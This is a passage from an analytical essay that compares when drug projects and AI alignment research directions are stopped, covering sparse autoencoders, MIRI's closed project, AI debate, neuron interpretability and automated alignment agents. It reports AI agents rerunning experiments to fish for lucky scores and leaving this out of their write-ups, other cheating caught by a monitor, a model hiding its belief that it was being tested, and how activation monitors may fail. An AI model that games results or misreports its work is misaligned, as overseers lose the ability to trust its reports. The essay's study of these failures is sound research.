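A third reason is that other methods are working better. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base the monitors it runs on its deployed models on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model being studied learns to describe a list of activations in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Like an SAE, the tool is trained to reconstruct activations, but its developers also tested it on a practical task. AI agents had to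 find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the tool did better than baselines without it. Anthropic also used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Subhash Kantamneni, who had shown how badly SAEs did against strong baselines, was one of the lead developers.

Under the continuation rule for drug projects, new needs and better methods matter as much as bad results because they raise the value of what the same people could do elsewhere, so they could justify leaving a plan that was going reasonably well. But outsiders learn less about the plan from a decision made largely for those reasons, just as they learn less about a drug when a company ends its trial for business reasons. It would be a mistake to read Anthropic's announcement as a finding that networks can't be fully explained.

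Similarly, an attempt to explain a whole network would probably fail the 18-month requirement even if it were going well, just as Pfizer apparently dropped GLP-1 despite good trial results. The requirement makes sense if dangerous systems are close, but if they are further away, it could remove the research that would have been most useful by the time they arrive.

### Who made the decisions

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
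|---|---|---|
| Announced | March and December 2025 | December 2026 |
| Set aside | Building better SAEs, then complete reverse-engineering | Full explanation of networks as the main aim |
| Evidence stressed most | SAEs lost to simpler methods | New safety needs |
| When work should pay off | Within about 10 years, preferably 2 to 5 | Now, or within 6 to 18 months |

Neither decision seems to have followed from a criterion written beforehand. DeepMind came closer, with a prediction, a baseline and a task that SAEs could fail, but its team had not set a score at which it would stop, and it decided what the failure meant after seeing it. Anthropic changed course gradually. By May 2026 it was already describing its interpretability work as "an evolving approach", and Lindsey explained the shift in a post after most of it had happened.

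Both teams present the decision as their own, and both had built what they set aside. Members of DeepMind's team had designed two widely used types of SAE and trained Gemma Scope. Anthropic's researchers had written one of the two 2023 papers that Kantamneni and colleagues credit with starting the wave of SAE research. Lindsey wasn't an author of that paper but worked on later methods in the same family.

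Based on Guenzel and Liu's findings on drug companies, we would expect such people to continue with their projects. One likely reason they didn't is that they lost little by stopping. Nobody had to leave, and their skills were useful for the new work. Nanda and colleagues even say they don't care whether people still call them an interpretability team. Chorus's staff were similarly free to drop their drugs.

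The builders also knew the method well enough to test it properly. They knew that SAEs trained without real conversations might deserve another try, whereas an outsider might have stopped after the first result or not known which baseline to use. But the builders also chose the task, interpreted the result and decided how long to wait. One critic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's admiration for its leading figures.

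DeepMind's team thinks it would have learned faster with practical tests from the start. If it had written in early 2024 that it would stop unless SAE probes matched linear probes on unfamiliar prompts by the end of the year, it might have saved a few months. But its members later weren't sure that even a perfect SAE could pass that test, so writing it in advance wouldn't have been enough without some thought about what a failure would mean.

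The two cases are probably not typical. The same critic thanked Nanda for the account and remarked, "Most people pivot quietly." A team with strong results elsewhere has less to lose by publishing a failure, and teams that kept going too long have no change of course to announce.

### How researchers use sparse autoencoders now

SAEs have mostly become a tool for finding things researchers weren't looking for, and Nanda and colleagues still recommend them for this. In one project they supervised, researchers studying false answers came across latents whose activity depended on whether the model had information about a person or place. By adjusting these latents, the researchers could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar things or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. Nanda and colleagues think researchers who already know what they are looking for will usually do better with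 labelled examples and a simpler method.

Anthropic kept using related methods after DeepMind had turned away from improving them. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Using features from a method related to the SAE, they traced the drop to an interaction between signs of harm and a feature linked to refusal. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Researchers can now also use newer tools for this kind of work. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved it.

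Some companies still see a use for SAEs as detectors. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* describes using them to find personal information in text, and suggests that earlier studies undervalued SAEs by testing them on clean labels and data much like the training data. Goodfire sells interpretability work, and its criticism isn't quite fair to studies that deliberately used wrong labels and unfamiliar prompts. But Nanda and colleagues accept a result on personal information as a counterexample to their general view, though they note that the SAE performed worse when the data was only in English. AstraZeneca rescued olaparib by finding the patients it suited, and SAEs may likewise suit a few kinds of data for which a simple probe isn't enough.

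## Alignment ideas that were set aside, and two that came back

DeepMind and Anthropic published enough about their interpretability work for others to check or continue it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, published almost none of its work on a project it began in 2017, and reported three years later that the project had mostly failed. Researchers publicly described problems with two other ideas, debate between AI systems and the study of single neurons, but both have since come back in some form.

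### MIRI's unpublished research

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. These systems work well, but people can't easily see how they reach their answers. According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), the institute was looking for a different foundation for AI that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They didn't expect the results to compete with ordinary AI at practical tasks soon.

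MIRI judged its progress by "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. Its example from earlier work was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The theory had no practical use, but a few years earlier nobody could have written down such a theory. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, admitted that the evidence for this kind of progress was mostly abstract argument, with few demonstrations. He wrote that staff had ideas about which short-term achievements would show they were on the right track, but he didn't set any out as targets.

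In 2018 MIRI also decided to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One reason was that an insight into how to align AI might help someone else build more powerful AI. Researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew nobody outside would hear their ideas, and explaining half-formed ideas took time. MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would get less scientific feedback and find it harder to recruit, and donors would be less able to tell whether the work deserved their money.

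Soares wrote in November 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon". A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares announced that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the project and the rest moved on to new ideas. MIRI's older theoretical research on how an agent should reason continued with a team of the same size.

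Soares didn't know whether they had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He was surer about the pace, which seemed too slow given how soon powerful AI might arrive. MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote something similar in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). As he understood his colleagues' view, the research had produced results, but too slowly to matter, though he noted that neither man had checked his account.

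A project can lose most of its value this way without any bad results. Suppose it has a 30% chance of ever succeeding and needs 15 more years. If there is a 50% chance that powerful AI is at least that far off, the project has a 15% chance of succeeding in time. If that 50% drops to 10%, the project's chance drops to 3%. Stopping may then be right, but the decision depends on a forecast, and forecasts can be badly wrong, as Pfizer's was about injections.

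### Learning from a closed project

Soares and Yudkowsky came up with some of the ideas behind the project and had the power to continue it. As its sponsors, they had reason to defend it, so their loss of hope is better evidence than a rival's criticism would be. But it is evidence about the project as a whole, and a researcher with a similar idea can't find out whether MIRI tried that idea, how far it got or what went wrong.

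Donors had the same problem while the work was going on. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year. Anyone relying on MIRI's public reports would have read about steady progress one December and failure the next, though large funders may have learned more in private.

MIRI's fear of helping others build dangerous AI was a serious reason for secrecy, and it could apply even to failed research. But MIRI could have kept its methods private and still published what it expected to achieve. If it had named a problem that its software should solve by the end of 2019, readers would at least have known which goal it had missed.

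MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it prioritized policy and communications over research, and began to argue for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI (2024) gave two main reasons in its strategy update. Its leaders had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and after ChatGPT's release the public and politicians had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers that autumn, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away. In its end-of-year report, MIRI (2024) described several new teams it was setting up for this strategy.

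One staff member stated her disagreement in the strategy update itself. She thought MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was still in research, and that it should do more technical work to support regulation. A commenter questioned the pessimism behind the change, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The failure of so few, similar attempts is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved in time, and even weaker evidence against any one of MIRI's unpublished ideas.

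### Debate, and errors that neither side can find

People will sometimes have to judge an AI system's answer to a question they couldn't work out themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI system argue against the first in front of a human judge. Suppose the first system answers that a bridge is safe and offers a calculation with 1,024 steps, too many for the judge to check. If the second system can identify a wrong step, it can point to the half of the calculation that contains it, then the quarter, and so on, until after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check.

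In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found several ways to cheat and designed rules against them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, they added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that was saved earlier in the debate and has no access to what happened afterward.

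They had no answer to what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. In the bridge example, an opponent who knew only that the conclusion was false would have to guess which half to attack in every round, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the bad step. The judge would nearly always end up looking at a correct step. The same would happen if the calculation were honest and a dishonest opponent insisted it contained an error, so the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

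A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but nobody is known to have found them. In a slightly tightened version of their example, a dishonest debater claims that it has none and picks a number *X*. It argues that no factor lies below *X*, and that none lies between *X* and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these claims must be false, but the honest opponent doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could repeatedly halve the range and find the factor in about a thousand rounds.

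Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. They were more worried about the physics questions they used in their experiments. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for each question that looked much like an honest one.

To build the argument, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, and the debater doesn't need to know which one.

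This undercut the mathematical case for debate. Earlier proofs had shown that a debate could settle questions whose full arguments were exponentially long, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge could trust only arguments the debaters had enough computing power to verify. In that case, the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and have an AI model check every step.

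### What stopped and what continued

Barnes and Christiano thought machine-learning experiments or theory would be more useful at that point than further debates between people. They turned to other approaches, including ways to make a model's generalisation from its training data trustworthy without checking each answer by debate.

Other researchers kept working on debate. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic called human-moderated debate between AI systems his group's main agenda in this area. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a study of whether debate helps people judge controversial claims and a sketch of how debate could support the case that an AI system is safe. It also lists prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving developed to deal with obfuscated arguments.

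The theoretical post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why researchers couldn't just require shorter arguments. An AI system may reach an answer by a short calculation that a person can't follow, while the version a person could follow is too long for the system to write out. The debaters therefore have to break the question down and explore only part of it, and obfuscated arguments cause problems at that step.

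In prover-estimator debate, a system called the prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. A second system, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover then has to choose one and mark its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a 50% chance. A prover that doesn't know where the factor lies can't tell which estimate is too low, so it gains nothing from making an argument whose error it can't find itself. The protocol requires the system that made the argument, rather than its honest opponent, to find the error.

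Brown-Cohen and Irving prove their result mathematically, assuming that training brings both systems close to their best strategies and that people judge the smallest claims reliably. An honest prover can win only if its argument is also stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities wouldn't change the conclusion. Without stability, the protocol still discourages dishonest arguments, but it may reject good ones too.

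Many arguments may fail this condition. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 separate true claims. If the estimator gives each claim a 99% chance, the conclusion appears to have only a 37% chance of being true. The prover would have to win a dispute over a single percentage point. Barnes and Christiano had already seen something like this in their honest physics arguments, where the honest side often could not win unless the judge was at least 99% confident about a small claim. The new protocol removes much of the danger that a dishonest system will win, but judges may still be unable to accept many true answers.

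### Reading single neurons again

The case against reading neurons one at a time also seemed strong when researchers made it. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues showed a car detector in an image model that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car wherever there was room. In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored how well people could explain the neurons of a small language model, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. A project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. A few researchers kept studying neurons, but much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

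In October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. No later part of the image model recovered the car information from the dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there for later use. This circuit was also the only one of its kind in the 2020 paper, and the only one Cammarata had ever seen.

Cammarata also retrained the image model, InceptionV1, with newer design features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. If neurons mixed concepts because the network had too few neurons, a redesign that added none shouldn't have helped so much.

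For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata also thinks many of the apparent exceptions are natural extensions of a neuron's original job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". This may well be right, but a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two topics, so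 the explanation could end up just relabeling the exceptions unless it makes predictions that can fail.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model, given these descriptions, could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description as vague as "about ships" might be enough. In a harder test, the model had to predict a neuron's activity token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the predicted activity, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They still found some neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

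In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a separate project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how neurons affect a model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running record of the text. Shone and Dunlap read these lists with the Jacobian lens and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

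One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shows why the older studies reached a different conclusion. It activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. The older studies were right that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but this didn't show that the neurons had unrelated effects on the output. The 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, and it relies on the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that noisy data can corrupt the lens's readings.

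### How far the new results go

A large network may still be hard to explain even if every neuron in it has one clear job. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. Someone explaining one of its predictions would therefore have about twenty times as many neurons to explain.

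All of this evidence comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

Neurons must also pass the practical test that sparse autoencoders failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons need no labels or extra training, so they could still be useful before anyone has examples of the problem. They also worked about as well as trained methods for changing models' behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

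The field probably moved on from neurons too early, at least in that it relied on weak evidence about why they were hard to read. It is less clear whether the field lost much by doing so, because some of the models and tools behind the new results didn't exist in 2020, and a team that had persisted might have spent years getting nowhere.

### What made the returns possible

Debate's critics described a problem precisely enough for others to work on it. Barnes and Christiano named it the obfuscated arguments problem, specified what each debater knew and explained how to construct an example, so Brown-Cohen and Irving could try to prove that a protocol defeated such arguments. The case against neurons was also specific enough to test. Because the 2020 paper had published its circuit, Cammarata could later check whether anything in the network used it as the paper had suggested.

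Writing an obstacle down can also discourage people from testing it. For years, researchers cited the mixing of concepts as a reason to study something other than neurons, although the original example was a single circuit. If they had stated that only one such circuit had been found, someone might have looked for a second one sooner.

Both returns also involved people who had worked on the ideas from the start. Irving had helped invent debate, had raised an early form of the problem and had commented on Barnes and Christiano's draft. Cammarata had helped find the evidence that the new essay rejects. They knew which parts of the old arguments were proven and which were guesses, which is hard to learn from a paper. New methods then gave them a reason to try again. For debate, the new method used probabilities where the old rules had required a specific error. For neurons, the new methods included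 better-designed networks, tools that read a neuron's output, and AI agents that could run many more experiments than a person.

MIRI's 2017 research has left outsiders much less to work with. Soares's three possible causes don't identify which idea to change, and some of the people who knew the details left in 2020. If another researcher gets past whatever stopped the project, perhaps no one outside MIRI will recognise it.

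## What carries over from drugs to alignment research

Drug companies and alignment teams have both stopped some projects too late and others too early. The table compares ten of these cases. The last column gives the mistake the decision-makers were more likely to make, judging by what happened later. Some of these verdicts are debatable.

| Case | Test | Comparison | Who decided | Criterion in advance? | Likelier error |
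|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilly's X32 | Whether the drug reached the brain | No agreed minimum | The drug's own team | No | False continuation |
| AstraZeneca, 2005–2010 | Whether a molecule was fit to advance | A minimum standard | Teams judged by their number of molecules | Only the minimum | False continuation |
| Pfizer's GLP-1 programme | Lower blood sugar in people | Leaders' doubts about injections | Senior leaders | None reported | False kill |
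| Aducanumab | Slower decline | Placebo | Biogen | Yes, a 20% chance of success | Unclear |
| Lecanemab, Phase II | Slower decline | Placebo | Eisai | Yes, an 80% probability of a set benefit | False kill |
| DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | Detecting harmful prompts | Linear probe | The team itself | Task and baseline, but no cut-off | False continuation |
| Anthropic's full explanation of networks | No single test | Other uses of the team's time | The team itself | None reported | False kill |
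| MIRI's 2017 research | Unpublished | Unpublished | Its leaders | None published | Unknown |
| Debate with human judges | Whether honest debaters win | Dishonest debaters | The researchers running it | None reported | False kill |
| Reading single neurons | Whether people can explain them | One concept per neuron | Many teams separately | No | False kill |

A team can commit in advance to a bad rule. Only Biogen and Eisai seem to have written down a numerical criterion, and each criterion came close to ending development of a drug that clears plaques.

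The alignment rows contain more false kills than directions that went on too long, but that may only reflect which cases are on record. Researchers who revive an idea usually explain why dropping it was a mistake, whereas outsiders can't easily tell a direction that has gone on too long from work in progress.

### No final trial

Lilly had chosen its measure of decline beforehand, so when solanezumab failed its third trial, the company could hardly dispute the result, though it could still argue about the reason. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure for the systems that worry them most.

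Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems published in 2025, explains that safety research will matter most in a world that AI has already transformed, so researchers have to choose projects now for systems and uses they can't foresee. Anthropic's alignment team considers its measurements of alignment fairly superficial, good enough for chatbots but not for systems that will act in high-stakes settings. The team asks what would make it comfortable releasing a model that could do extreme harm but generally avoids doing so in the laboratory, and treats the question as unsolved.

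Even methods that work well today have this weakness. A monitor that reads a model's activations has to learn from examples of bad behaviour, and if the model hasn't produced any, researchers must make them up. Anthropic sees a substantial risk that a monitor trained this way won't recognise real bad behaviour. The linear probes that Smith and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on unfamiliar harmful prompts, but these were user requests, so the result doesn't show whether a probe, or a sparse autoencoder, would detect a model that was itself planning harm.

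Researchers can run something like a sequence of trials on problems they can already score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one with an early and a late stage. The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the gap that training closed between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two researchers spent seven days on promising published methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days at a cost of about $18,000 and closed 97%.

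The agents' best method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, two areas the agents hadn't worked on. Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its commercial training systems, and found no statistically significant improvement. This is like a drug candidate that does very well in the laboratory but fails in patients.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested methods in more stages. Their AI agents looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), and tried to improve scores on three to five standard tests. The researchers then tried the best methods on a test the agents had never seen, in audits where another AI invents situations to provoke the behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.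 The methods did better than no treatment at nearly every stage. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

Chen and colleagues had less power to detect side effects. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with 200 or 300 questions per test, they couldn't reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They also didn't check whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. Their last stage is harder to pass than their first, but passing it still isn't something people care about for its own sake, as patients care about survival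 or memory.

AI models also change every few months, whereas a disease tends to stay the same while a company develops a drug for it. A test that predicted well for one model may predict badly for its successor, particularly if the successor can detect that it is being tested.

### Few bets and shared assumptions

Drug companies have base rates, so a manager needs an unusual reason to give a new drug a 50% chance of approval. Alignment researchers have no comparable base rate because they haven't agreed on a list of research directions or a definition of success. Even if they agreed that 3 of 20 finished directions had succeeded, a rate of 15% and similar to that of large drug companies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38% with so few directions.

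Arb Research has come fairly close to making such a list. Its 2025 review organises about 800 links by research agenda, often naming each agenda's funders and critics, and tries to track what didn't work out. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they mostly captured work that was already easy to write up. They estimate that 10 to 50 people work full-time on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, and more than 500 on steering models' behaviour through training and similar methods.

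Many people work on steering, but their projects probably offer far fewer independent chances of success than their number suggests. Arb Research lists assumptions behind this work, including that models will find it hard to deceive without practice, that alignment is a superficial feature of a model, and that training for good behaviour also removes bad behaviour. If one of these is false, many projects could fail together, like AstraZeneca's seven back-up molecules, which all had the same toxic effect.

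AI agents can add many attempts without adding much variety. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods from their agents. Of the methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own better answers, a technique already prominent in the literature. When Anthropic didn't give its agents different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

### The numbers missing from Lilly's rule

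Lilly's rule for a separate early stage needs three numbers: the share of projects that get through it, the share of those that succeed, and the early stage's cost relative to the late stage's. For alignment, only the early cost is available, and only for some kinds of work. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and they tested roughly 150 methods for each kind of bad behaviour, which comes to about $6 per method, plus half an hour of training on one GPU.

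Little data exists for the late stage. Anthropic's account of the Claude Sonnet 4 trial doesn't include its cost, and one method that showed no significant gain isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The share of methods that advance isn't informative yet either, because Anthropic just picked the best one.

At $6 a test, the cost condition hardly matters. Almost any test that passes good ideas more often than bad ones would lower the cost of each success, provided there are always more ideas to try. But alignment may not have many more whole research directions to try. Suppose it has ten, two of which would work, and a free test that passes half of the good ones and a third of the bad. On average, the test would leave 3.7 directions to fund instead of ten, and the share that succeed would rise from 20% to about 27%. But the test would have a one in four chance of rejecting both directions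 that work.

A drug company that kills a good molecule by mistake can often find another. In a field with few research directions, false kills probably do more harm relative to false continuations than they do at Lilly. This matters much less when choosing among 150 variants of a training method, because a similar variant may do just as well.

### What could keep an alignment project going

Guenzel and Liu had thousands of drug projects to study. Alignment research has no comparable set of projects, so examples can suggest where the same pressures exist but not how strong they are.

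**Sunk costs** in alignment research are largely skills and reputations tied to one method. Unlike money already spent, skills affect what someone can achieve next. An expert on sparse autoencoders will probably do better work on them next year than a newcomer would, and can reasonably consider this when deciding whether to continue, but shouldn't treat the expertise as evidence that the method works.

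*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* found that the new autoencoder designs of 2023 and 2024 were no more useful for probing than older ones. These designs may be an example of researchers improving what they already knew how to improve. Defenders can answer that researchers had no better score to work with. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that autoencoders may be useful for other tasks. And some members of DeepMind's team had designed autoencoders but still chose to stop, which suggests that they weren't strongly attached to the method.

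Managers may not be able to redirect such people easily. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that researchers will work on whatever they are going to work on and that he very rarely gets to assign anybody to anything.

**Sponsors.** Much of the field depends on a few AI companies and funders. Arb Research's review lists "most of the industry" as the funder of the steering work. For unlearning, it lists the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian governments' AI safety institutes, and AI companies. Coefficient Giving also funded the review. At the five large companies in the review, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff, and at one of them less than 1%.

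A sponsor in this position could keep funding a weak idea, or end several good ones at once by changing its mind. It can also influence what outsiders choose to study. Anthropic wrote its list of open problems partly because researchers struggle to find work that AI developers will use. The team calls the list a "tasting menu" and says some of the problems are ones it has no capacity to work on itself. Such guidance helps because a safety method that no developer adopts won't protect anyone. None of this shows that a funder has kept an alignment project going because it had backed the project before. That behavior would be closer to what Guenzel and Liu found among chief executives.

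**Reframing.** When a method fails, its supporters can say that it will work on more capable models. In drug development, this would be a poor excuse because a molecule doesn't improve while the company waits, but AI models improve quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design AI experiments and found that the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Someone who said in 2025 that an idea needed a better model may well have been right. But nobody can show that such a claim is false unless its supporters say how much better the model has to be.

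Anthropic offered a mild version after the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. It suggested that the scoring had been too simple and that testing only one idea was not enough. It also observed that agents exploit quirks of the particular models and datasets they are given, and called this a limitation "at least at their current capabilities". This is a fair revision by the standard applied to the amyloid trials if it leads to a test that could fail.

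Anthropic proposed letting agents test their ideas on several datasets as they worked. Chen and colleagues later did something similar with a newer model and found that methods generalised when agents had to improve results on several tests at once, but not when they worked on only one. This supports the explanation about quirks, but it concerns a different problem and doesn't show that the method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 would have worked with better scoring.

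### What an agent's result is worth

An agent that could find out within a week whether an idea works would give alignment teams something like Chorus for a few thousand dollars. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that chatbots adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and GPU credits. Researchers from the original papers then reviewed the results.

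The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents often gave up on ideas too early. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other ran small experiments on artificially altered data and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap". Pfizer's reviewers had found the same problem in drug trials that never properly tested the idea behind them.

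The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected their drafts in every round. They responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to write up a failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Two thirds of the collaborators they surveyed thought that the software around the model might explain a failed run, so the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The new run had many of the same problems, although this agent spent its whole budget in about two days.

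*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that casts doubt on positive results too. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human invention that neither had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

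Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, Fable 5.1, started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, which was a false kill of a method already known to work.

These failures limit how much a quick test should change anyone's confidence in an idea. In the earlier drug example, a failed trial that had properly tested an idea lowered the idea's chance of being right from 30% to 8%. If an agent's quick test succeeds 40% of the time when the idea is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, a failure would lower that 30% only to 22%, and a success would raise it to 63%. But if the agent can rerun the test without reporting it, a success is much weaker evidence. A useless method with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries.

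Chen and colleagues guarded against this better than most. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any result and couldn't change the description afterwards. A monitor checked the code, and the final test stayed hidden. A later search found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, including 26 in which the agent reran the same model hoping for a better score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. The researchers caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

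Agents are also getting better at choosing experiments, at least when there is a score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn had each model design experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate agent did the coding, then compared the model with the best of at least two human experts per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the experts with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The problems were deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much alignment research. Still, Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran on an older model, and a newer one might not give up so soon.

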